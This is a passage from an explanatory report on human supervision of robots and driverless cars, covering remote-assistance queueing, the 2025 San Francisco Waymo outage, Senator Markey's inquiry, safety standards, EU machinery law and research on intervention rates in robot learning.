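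answer time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the agent is busy. Here that gives 1 × 0.67 / 0.33, or two minutes. About one request in eight waits longer than five minutes, although the agent is idle for a third of the shift.

The wait grows quickly as the agent gets busier, and it shrinks when several agents share one queue. The table again uses two requests an hour per robot and one minute per answer. It doesn't account for waiting robots sending no further requests, which would shorten the longest waits somewhat.

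| Robots | Agents | Time each agent is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 1 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 1 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 40 | 2 | 67% | 48 seconds |
| 100 | 5 | 67% | 12 seconds |

With 30 robots, a single agent would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing. If five agents share 100 robots, each agent still has 20 robots on average, but the wait is a tenth as long because someone is more likely to be free. This gives large operators an advantage. Answering faster helps even more. If each answer took only ten seconds, as in warehouse picking, one agent could serve 120 robots at the same 67 percent workload, with an average wait of 20 seconds.

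Whether a wait for remote help is acceptable depends on the work. A two-minute wait hardly matters when a robot is folding laundry, but it is long for a car in a traffic lane and too long for a robot that is already tipping a pan of hot water. Remote assistance prevents harm only if the robot can keep itself and everyone nearby safe until someone responds.

### When many robots ask at once

The queueing model assumes that robots get into trouble independently, but a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update can stop them all at once. If all 20 robots in the example requested help at the same moment, the last would wait about 19 minutes. Pooling 100 robots among five agents cuts the ordinary wait to 12 seconds, but it would not shorten this one, because each agent would still have 20 requests to answer.

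On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike, which created a backlog. The slow answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

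The city's account is harsher. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and one response took almost an hour.

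Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the two are hard to separate here. Requesting confirmation that is rarely needed is a precaution when one car does it, but the cars become obstacles when hundreds do it at the same time. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could depend on moving another first. An agent who treats each car as a separate request may not see that.

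Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars need help. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and it began sending cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the San Francisco hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for putting urgent problems first. These changes are sensible, but the most important one moves a decision from the human agent to the car. Permanent human help seems to work only if the robots can manage without it in situations that affect all of them.

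Companies often describe a stop as the safe fallback. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said that if no specialist answered one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. For one truck, this means a failed task at worst. But many such failures at once can do harm even if every vehicle stops gently, as the ambulance in San Francisco shows.

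More stoppages have followed. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). It is unclear whether slow remote assistance contributed that time.

### What Markey asked seven companies

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that none of the seven would disclose how often people help its vehicles. Markey argues that if people help often, the companies' claims of autonomy are exaggerated.

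In their letters, the companies gave various reasons for not disclosing how often their cars request help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it was "not material" to judging its cars, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. It added that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting requests, so the numbers could mislead. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality, Tesla cited trade secrets, and Zoox pointed to its public crash reports.

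Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, which is good evidence that its cars have learned to get around them. However, Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show whether its cars need less help overall. About 94 percent of requests now concern something else, as people who think unusual situations will never run out would expect.

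Waymo and May Mobility have a point that raw counts of help requests can mislead, because a request that the car withdraws after a second is very different from one that leaves it blocking a junction for ten minutes. That is a reason to publish better figures, such as answered requests per thousand miles, the time agents spend on each and the longest waits. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many cars one agent can safely serve, or how close the system is to being overloaded on an ordinary day. Anyone who wants people on call permanently has less reason than most to hide the help rate, since a rate above zero is no embarrassment to them.

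Standards for the agents also differed. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use staff abroad, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, had confirmed at a Senate hearing on 4 February that Waymo uses agents there, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Those agents need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The other companies require an American licence, though Motional exempts a few agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

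Markey considers this unsafe because road rules differ between countries, and he also worries about slower connections and foreign data-protection rules. Waymo replied that it teaches overseas agents the local road rules, tests all agents on each type of request, retrains them every six months and keeps the most complex emergencies for its American team. It also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit the programme in 2025. A driving licence seems a crude standard, because agents don't need one to see whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat, and an ordinary American driving test doesn't cover advising a robot around a crash scene. Testing agents on each type of request is better, provided someone outside the company can check how hard the tests are to pass.

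How much an agent's location and licence matter also depends on what the agent can do. Aurora, Nuro and Zoox limit their agents to advice. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, which requires more skill and a better connection than giving advice.

### Rules proposed since the investigation

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey published his report in March. On 31 March, Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, urging it to investigate the companies' operations. His office promised a bill with reporting requirements and standards for operators' location, qualifications and connection delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January, would make companies report unplanned stoppages, injuries and miles driven. Stoppage figures would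 show how often help came too late or did not work, though not how often people help.

A House bill on driverless trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, goes further on staffing and would require all remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be physically in the United States or its territories (Hoodline, *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that remote drivers would need proper qualifications and licences, and that the Department of Transportation could require extra training for work with school buses, public transport or hazardous loads. The bill covers commercial vehicles, so it would probably not affect Waymo's agents in the Philippines. Aurora already keeps all its specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania.

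Representative Kevin Mullin, whose California district includes San Mateo, introduced a bill in July to address failures like San Francisco's. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) links the bill to Waymo cars that had delayed emergency crews and worsened traffic jams. According to Truck News' *Bill would task NHTSA with creating safety standards for AVs*, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would set up a 24-hour hotline for officials and let them order driverless vehicles to avoid an area. These orders may prove more useful than the hotline because they could reach a whole fleet at once, without officials having to wait for an available agent.

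## The case for safety that does not depend on a watching person

Remote help protects people only if the connection works, an agent is free and the robot can safely wait. The last two conditions failed in San Francisco's power cut. People who hold the third view accept that supervisors help finish work and teach robots, but they do not want anyone's safety to depend on them. They would rely instead on the robot's physical limits and on simple safeguards that act whether or not anyone is watching. They would also let a supervisor leave only after someone other than the developer has examined the evidence.

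### What a supervisor cannot guarantee

A robot's safety record applies only to the policy it was running at the time. After retraining, the policy may mishandle situations that it used to handle well, and a company can send the new version to a thousand robots overnight. Supervisors who have learned where the old version went wrong may then watch for the wrong mistakes. A software update cannot make an arm heavier or its motors more powerful, so those physical limits hold for every version of the policy.

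Supervisors are also slow compared with machinery. If an arm moves at 1.5 metres a second and a remote operator needs one second to notice a problem and press stop, the arm travels 1.5 metres in that time, enough to sweep a counter clear. A sensor that triggers the brakes within a hundredth of a second lets it travel 1.5 centimetres before braking starts. Engineers can also measure how often such a sensor fails, whereas a person's attention may lapse after hours without a problem.

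Independent evidence matters mainly because of incentives. A company such as Tau saves its operators' wages when it judges its own robots ready, while an outside examiner gains nothing from that decision. The examiner could also insist on seeing figures that companies prefer to keep private, such as the help rates that all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey. Honest developers need this check too, because they tend to test for problems they have already thought of.

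### Why mass and speed limit the harm

When a robot arm hits someone, their body absorbs some of its kinetic energy, which is ½mv² for a mass m moving at speed v. An arm with an effective mass of 8 kilograms, meaning that it hits as hard as a free 8-kilogram object would, carries ½ × 8 × 1.5² = 9 joules at 1.5 metres a second. Reducing the effective mass to a quarter or the speed to half would lower this to 2.25 joules.

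The force of the blow also depends on how far the padding, the arm's joints and the person's body give way. If together they behave like a spring of stiffness k, the arm stops when the spring has absorbed all the arm's kinetic energy, so ½kx² = ½mv², where x is how far the spring has compressed. The peak force, kx, is therefore v√(mk). The table uses a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre.

| Effective mass | Speed | Energy | Peak force |
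|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1.5 m/s | 9 J | 424 N |
| 8 kg | 0.75 m/s | 2.25 J | 212 N |
| 2 kg | 1.5 m/s | 2.25 J | 212 N |
| 2 kg | 0.75 m/s | 0.56 J | 106 N |

Reducing the stiffness to a quarter would halve each force again. This is why designers use padding and compliant joints, which yield when pushed, and why Embodied AI moved AIR's motors from its arms to its torso.

The calculation assumes that the motors stop pushing on contact. If they keep pushing, even a slow arm can crush a hand against a worktop, so the robot also needs a cap on motor force. Shape matters too, because a push that is harmless from a padded forearm can drive a knife into someone. Goldberg told CBS News that a humanoid's grippers could pinch someone who tries to pick the robot up, and a pinch needs hardly any kinetic energy.

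The 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets maximum forces and pressures for contact between robots and people in factories. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, these limits are now part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (February 2025) covers that standard's revision. Embodied AI says it is designing AIR to ISO/TS 15066. It plans to add the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, in 2027.

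### Keeping distance and overriding the policy

A robot that is too heavy or fast to touch people safely has to be kept away from them, traditionally by a fence. The alternative is a sensor that detects when a person comes too close and triggers a protective stop, which halts the robot without anyone pressing a button. The necessary distance depends on how far both of them move before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 metres a second while it moves toward them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to brake. The person covers 64 centimetres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 10 centimetres before braking and 15 while braking. The sensor must therefore trigger the stop when they are at least 89 centimetres apart, plus a margin for measurement error.

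Software can enforce similar limits on the robot's movements. The policy proposes an action, and a separate program calculates where the arm would be after that action and how much room it would then need to stop. If the arm could still stop within its limits, the program allows the action. Otherwise, it overrides the policy and stops the arm.

Such a program can consist of a few fixed rules about position, speed and force, so it is far easier to test and certify than a learned policy with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer can retrain the policy without changing the program that restrains it. The wheeled robots that Black and colleagues described had no such program.

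A simple override can respond only to what its sensors reliably measure. It can detect that an arm is moving too fast, but not that the glass in its gripper is full. Recognising a full glass, or a toddler partly hidden behind a chair, usually takes machine learning, and an override that relies on it has some of the same weaknesses as the policy it restrains.

### Why cutting the power does not make a legged robot safe

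An ordinary factory arm stands on a fixed base, and brakes can lock its joints when the power goes off, so cutting the power is a good emergency measure. A legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. Without power, its knees may buckle, and if brakes lock its joints in mid-step, it falls over.

A fall can be much worse than a blow from an arm. If a 60-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases 60 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 470 joules. That is roughly 50 times the energy of the 8-kilogram arm at the higher speed in the table. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but it could be more than enough to injure a small child.

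Stopping a humanoid safely means bringing it down under control, as Tau's safety mode does. For those few seconds the robot still needs power, motors, sensors and balancing software, and any of these may be what failed. Engineers can add a reserve battery or a second computer, but the stop then becomes almost as complicated as walking and much harder to certify than a brake. Doing without legs is simpler on flat floors, and Embodied AI gives this as a reason for putting AIR on wheels.

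### Safety standards for humanoids

Existing standards do not fully cover these machines. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found in its study of humanoids that most standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has considered a new standard for self-balancing industrial robots. According to the proposal, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover factories.

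ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation, with several stages to go. It covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so a humanoid that starts work under full teleoperation would seem to fall outside the standard until the policy takes over. A second part will later cover fitting the robots into particular workplaces.

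Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* and gives a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. A European version is also in preparation, and a listing from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1*, 2026) links it to the EU's new machinery law. Until the standard is finished, companies that use two-legged robots carry the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*.

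Safety standards for home robots are further behind. ISO is revising the 12-year-old ISO 13482, but the proposed text contains no limits or test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises this omission. It matters for the third view because, without limits to check or tests to run, an outside examiner can do little more than read the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

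China may have moved faster. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes it as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids, and says this standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice certifies the workspace. An intelligent robot can still fall on someone, so certifying intelligence would not replace limits on force and speed.

### California's three permits

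California lets companies remove the safety driver from autonomous vehicles only in steps. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the latest version of the rules on 28 April, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months. A company must test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply to deploy the vehicle commercially, and it needs a separate permit for each step.

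Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy vehicles must complete 500,000. A truck company therefore needs a million miles before deployment, though CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that it can drive up to 400,000 of them in other jurisdictions. The requirement for light vehicles is modest. An average American motorist drives 50,000 miles in about four years, and four years without a serious crash would be little evidence of how safe a driver is.

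More therefore depends on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The evidence still comes from the manufacturer, which writes the safety case and collects the test miles, but a public authority decides whether to grant the permit, and it has no clear threshold for doing so. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the rules refer to an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury but do not define it. This lets officials respond to problems that nobody foresaw, but a company cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

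The DMV can revoke a permit or restrict a fleet's size, locations, speed or the weather in which it operates. These powers are valuable because they make the withdrawal of human drivers reversible. If cars struggle in fog, officials can keep them off the road in fog without putting drivers back into every car.

A driverless operation still involves people. The rules set training and licensing requirements for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. Representative Mullin's bill would create a similar power nationally.

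These rules cover vehicles on public roads and do not govern when Tau may withdraw the operator from a robot in a San Francisco kitchen. A similar system for household robots could issue permits by task, so a robot might vacuum alone years before it was allowed to carry a hot pan alone.

### What EU law asks of machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Its order of priorities is close to the third view. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then add safeguards against those that remain, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. An emergency stop may back up other safeguards but cannot replace them. It also must not create additional risks, which rules out simply cutting the power to a standing humanoid. Designers must also consider the principle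 of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is most of what an operator does under continuous monitoring.

Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" face further requirements. The manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the behaviour evolving as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so manufacturers may dispute whether the term covers a policy that stops learning before sale.

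The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A learned system that spots people and stops the arm would need this assessment if it counts as self-evolving. A learned policy that only loads dishes would not need it on that ground, provided that fixed limits on speed and force protected people. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to build a simple override, but the law may not require anyone independent to examine the policy that decides where to put a hot pan.

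The European Union requires autonomous mobile machines to perform their safety functions by themselves, even when following a remote order. Where relevant, a machine must also have a supervisory function that alerts a person to danger and lets them stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is off, but the supervisor does not have to watch continuously.

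These rules may not cover some home robots. The regulation excludes household appliances that already fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, and it is unclear whether a humanoid such as NEO counts as an appliance. The regulation also excludes cars, which have their own safety law.

### Human oversight and the new EU dates

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it, and halt it "in a safe state". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so Article 14 does not require constant supervision of every robot.

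However, Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products still covered by the detailed requirements. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

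*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, notes that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months before the new requirements on AI do. During that time, its general safety requirements, including those on emergency stops and self-evolving control systems, will bind manufacturers.

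### Useful robots and boiling water

Critics of physical limits object that a robot too weak to hurt anyone is too weak for much of the work. Any load the robot carries also adds to the mass that could hit somebody. If the 2-kilogram arm in the table picks up a 5-kilogram casserole, its kinetic energy at 1.5 metres a second rises from 2.25 joules to 7.9. To get back to 2.25 joules it must slow to 0.8 metres a second, and it still needs motors strong enough to lift the dish.

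Defenders answer that the limits can change with the situation. A robot can work at full speed in an empty room and slow down when someone enters, and heavy loads can go to fenced machines such as Amazon's Vulcan. This works well in a warehouse, but in a small kitchen, a robot that halts whenever someone comes within 89 centimetres would rarely finish a job while the family is at home. Speed matters less there, though, since few households would mind if loading the dishwasher took 12 minutes instead of Figure's four.

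Boiling water is a harder problem because a litre of it moving at 0.2 metres a second has only 0.02 joules of kinetic energy but can still cause severe burns. An override that keeps the arm slow and gentle will not prevent a slow spill. ISO 25785-1 does not cover comparable hazards in factories, such as loads of acid or molten metal.

One reply is to forbid dangerous tasks, as 1X did when it at first blocked NEO from all cooking. Another is to change the equipment, such as by giving the robot a kettle with a locking lid. These measures work for hazards someone has already identified, but a weak robot could also leave the gas on or hand someone the wrong medicine. The objection largely holds, because physical limits can make collisions tolerable but other hazards need their own safeguards. A task with no adequate safeguard needs a ban or a supervisor.

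### What strict proof costs

Requiring proof of safety before a supervisor leaves also harms people. Someone who cannot bend down might benefit from an imperfect robot that picks things up from the floor, but must go without it while examiners assess it. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, every month of delay allows injuries they would have prevented. Delay also keeps robots from gaining experience in real homes, which supporters of temporary supervision consider essential to making them safe.

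California's sequence partly addresses this, because the car can learn on public roads while a safety driver is still in it. Strict limits can even help a robot learn, because its supervisor can wait longer before stepping in. For example, a light, slow robot with a plastic plate can fumble, recover and try again.

Updates are more difficult. If an outside examiner has approved the physical limits and the override, the developer can retrain a vacuuming policy as often as it likes, because the worst the robot can do is bump into things. A new cooking policy might make the robot carry a pan differently, so the examiner would have to check it again. Examining every update from scratch would delay all of them, including those that fix dangerous faults. Requiring the robot to pass a fixed set of tests on hazardous tasks after each update would be quicker, but the proposed revision of ISO 13482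 contains no such tests.

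## Whether robots need less help as they learn

Temporary supervision makes sense only if robots come to need much less help, and keeping people on call is affordable only if each robot rarely needs them. Both views therefore depend on how the intervention rate changes as training continues. The rate usually falls in published experiments, but most of them measure only the time a supervisor spends at the controls. That time is a poor guide to how long somebody has to watch the robot and to whether it is safe alone.

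### From DAgger to human takeovers

Most methods of learning from corrections descend from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the interactive training that Ross and colleagues analysed, in which an expert states the right action for each situation the robot reaches. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, write the dataset after round m as

D(m) = E ∪ B(0) ∪ B(1) ∪ … ∪ B(m)

where E is the set of original demonstrations and B(k) is what the robot and its helpers recorded in round k. Training on D(m) gives the policy for round m + 1. The engineers keep the early data, which helps the policy hold on to what it has already learned.

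DAgger is hard for a human expert. The robot stays in control, so the expert must work out the right movement for a tilting plate while the robot does something else with it, and must not intervene even if the policy is about to drop it. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version that Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the expert takes over and does the task, and the policy trains only on the demonstrations and the stretches under human control. This is easier for people and leads to fewer dropped plates, but the policy no longer learns the expert's action for every situation it reaches. A year later, Mandlekar and colleagues also kept the robot's own actions in the training data and gave the human corrections extra weight.

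### What Sirius does with a takeover

Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues built, also learns from when a person intervenes. An intervention suggests that the person expected the robot to fail, so the robot's actions just before it were probably wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's ordinary actions, and its actions just before an intervention.

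An operator demonstrates the task 30 to 80 times, depending on its difficulty, to give the robot a passable first policy. The robot then works while the operator watches, ready to take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob the operator pushes and twists to move the gripper. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on the data from all earlier rounds, and the robot switches to it in the next round.

Each class gets a weight in training:

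weight = target share ÷ actual share

The target share is one half for interventions and zero for pre-intervention actions. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's ordinary actions make up the rest. The table applies these shares to an invented dataset.

| Class | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot's ordinary actions | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
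| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Here a corrected step counts about nine times as much as an ordinary one. When Liu and colleagues varied the weights in simulation, performance was best with a target share of one half for interventions, and it dropped if any class lost its special weighting.

The pre-intervention class is the crudest part of the scheme. It covers the last 15 actions before a takeover, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot performs about 15 actions in that time. If another operator takes four seconds, the first half of the mistake stays in the data as ordinary behaviour for the robot to copy. If an operator steps in too early, training ignores 15 actions that may have been fine.

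Interventions also held much of the useful information. For one simulated task, Liu and colleagues cut the stored data from more than 3,000 runs to 500 by discarding the runs with the fewest interventions first. The policy did at least as well and trained twice as fast. This suggests that a robot's successful solo runs teach it rather little. If so, learning will slow down as interventions become rare.

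### Three rounds with Sirius

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot arm. In one simulated task, the arm fitted a square nut onto a post. In the other, it put a hook into a tiny hole and hung a wrench on it. The real arm fitted two gears onto their shafts in one task, and in the other it opened a drawer, put a coffee pod into its holder and closed the drawer. Each task went through three rounds of deployment and retraining.

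With the operator's help, the robot always completed the task. Liu and colleagues also tested the policies without help, using 100 trials for each saved version in simulation and 32 for each method on the real arm. Success rates rose steadily over the rounds. They report that Sirius outperformed the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on the real arm.

Liu and colleagues found that the intervention rate, counted in steps, fell on all four tasks, and fell more than with Mandlekar and colleagues' method. They plot the rates for each round but do not state the values. On the nut task, takeovers became less frequent and shorter. In ten consecutive runs of the gear task from an early round, the operator intervened a lot, but in ten from the last round, the robot worked by itself most of the time.

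This is good evidence that corrections can reduce the need for further corrections, at least on a task that stays the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because only one operator supervised each task and each real-world result comes from a single training run and 32 trials. If a policy succeeds in 29 of 32 trials, or 91 percent, its true success rate could plausibly be between 75 and 98 percent.

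The rounds also got longer as the robot improved. A round ended when the operator's corrections added up to a third as many steps as the original demonstrations. This makes the comparison between methods fair, since each learns from the same amount of correction, but a better robot needs correction less often, so its rounds take longer. If a round requires 3,000 corrected steps, the operator must watch the robot work for 10,000 steps at an intervention rate of 30 percent, and for 100,000 steps at 3 percent.

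### ARMADA and the mistakes that corrections cannot fix

Yu and colleagues tried to speed up learning by changing what happens after a failure. In their system, ARMADA, software monitors the robots and calls an operator when a robot seems to be failing. If the robot has made a mess, it rewinds to its position before things went wrong while a person puts the objects back. The operator then shows it how to continue. Without the rewind, the robot would learn nothing from some failures, because once a cup of marbles has tipped over, no correction can finish the pouring.

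One team trained robots to pour marbles into a bowl, hang a mug on a holder, put a mango in a drawer and fold a towel, starting from 50 demonstrations per task. They ran three rounds, retraining the robots after the first and second. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for another method, Sirius, on the same tasks. Success rates improved more than four times as much as with Sirius, which hardly helped with the mug and the towel.

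The fall in interventions overstates ARMADA's advantage over Sirius, because rewinding made ARMADA need more help in the first round. For example, if ARMADA went from 50 percent to 26.7 and Sirius from 35 percent to 26.2, ARMADA would show a much larger fall, even though the robots would end up needing almost the same amount of help. The gain in success rates is stronger evidence that rewinding helps, and when Yu and colleagues switched rewinding off, the policies improved noticeably less.

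After retraining, the robot still sometimes misjudged how far the mug had turned or how deeply its gripper had closed on the cup of marbles. Yu and colleagues conclude that corrections alone cannot completely fix such errors, because the robot does not perceive its situation accurately. A better camera angle or a touch sensor might help. These failures suggest that the intervention rate could level off above zero even for a mug that the robot handles every day, and not only because of the rare situations that supporters of permanent help usually cite.

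### Corrections combined with reinforcement learning

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence combined human corrections with reinforcement learning. The researchers doubt that corrections are enough by themselves, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts do not correct it consistently, and a takeover cannot teach finer points such as speed. In their method, RECAP, people correct the large mistakes and the robot refines the rest of its behavior from its own attempts.

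After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A second model, the value function, learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. It can then judge a stretch of work by its advantage:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose the model predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The robot has done better than expected, with an advantage of 200 − 120 − 50 = 30. If the robot drops the shirt instead and the prediction rises to 260, the advantage is 200 − 260 − 50 = −110.

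RECAP keeps both good and bad actions in the training data and labels each one's advantage as positive or negative. The policy learns to produce both kinds, and engineers then give it the positive label to get good actions. Human corrections are always labeled positive. This assumes that people always correct well, which is in tension with the remark about inconsistent experts.

On espresso drinks and varied laundry, two of the hardest tasks, training on the robots' own experience more than doubled the number of tasks they completed per hour and roughly halved their failures. Success rates were above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. Amin and colleagues also had the system make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

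The robots did not always need corrections. They learned to fold T-shirts and shorts only from attempts without corrections, 300 in each of two rounds, and their success rate passed 90 percent after the first round. In a stricter test, also without corrections, a policy learned to fold one shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97 percent of attempts. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 solo attempts and 360 that included interventions in each round. Output per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second.

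These are among the strongest results for robots that learn from experience, but Amin and colleagues report success and speed, not how often people intervened. They acknowledge that the system is not fully autonomous, since people still label attempts, make corrections and reset the scene. Halving the failures may not free a supervisor, because a robot that makes ten drinks an hour and spoils one instead of two still needs somebody once an hour.

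Reinforcement learning also needs a decent starting point. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), engineers first train a policy by imitation, if necessary, until it succeeds about 40 percent of the time. The robot then practises with an operator available to take over. The operator's corrections reduce the trial and error it needs.

### Why intervention rates are hard to compare

Some recent experiments report very low intervention rates. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reports an average success rate of 89.67 percent on five real tasks with only 0.77 percent human intervention. That intervention rate is low partly because other software could also take control, either to correct the arm's path or to run a program structured around the task. The learned policy also improved. On a ring-transfer task, its share of control rose from 35.78 to 90.51 percent, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33 percent.

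The result also depends on what researchers count. *Q-OIL* (2026) compares a new training method with a standard combination of imitation and reinforcement learning. While a robot learned to assemble a bag, the operator took over 17 times with the new method and 36 times with the standard one, a reduction of more than half. But the share of steps under human control fell by only just over a quarter, from 25.2 to 18.1 percent. A manager planning staff would draw different conclusions from these two measures.

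*Habilis-β* (2026) defines an intervention differently. In continuous runs that typically last an hour, it counts one when the robot exceeds a time limit or the operator stops it. A robot that fumbles for most of the allotted time and then succeeds therefore needs no intervention, though a Sirius operator might have taken over. *BEE* (2026) warns against directly comparing the intervention rates in its own table, because the methods it tests use human help differently.

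Robots with different success rates can also have the same intervention rate. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a training method that gives the robot more practice on difficult situations. The human-controlled share of the work generally fell from round to round. It was similar to the share under a competing method, although the two methods produced policies with different success rates in separate tests. Practicing difficult situations can keep the intervention rate up while the robot improves, and practicing easy ones can lower it.

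### Interventions at customers' sites

The most useful record would follow the same robots at the same sites for months, with everyone counting interventions the same way. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from Weave and Ultra, two companies that use its models commercially, but neither account is such a record.

Weave's robots fold laundry in homes and businesses in the San Francisco area, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the early, general phase of training, interventions per load fell by 50 percent and repeated missed grasps by 42 percent. This supports the claim that data from the workplace reduces the need for help there. But the result compares two versions of a model, so it does not show whether the improvement would continue for a year.

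One of Ultra's robots, which pack online orders in warehouses, completed a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, as it is in Weave's figures, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra still employs a remote intervention team and uses its corrections to train the next model.

No maker of learning robots that handle objects appears to have published a month-by-month record of interventions. Plus One's figures for warehouse picking come closest, but they compare one early trial with a later fleet instead of following the same robots.

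### Eight hours of watching

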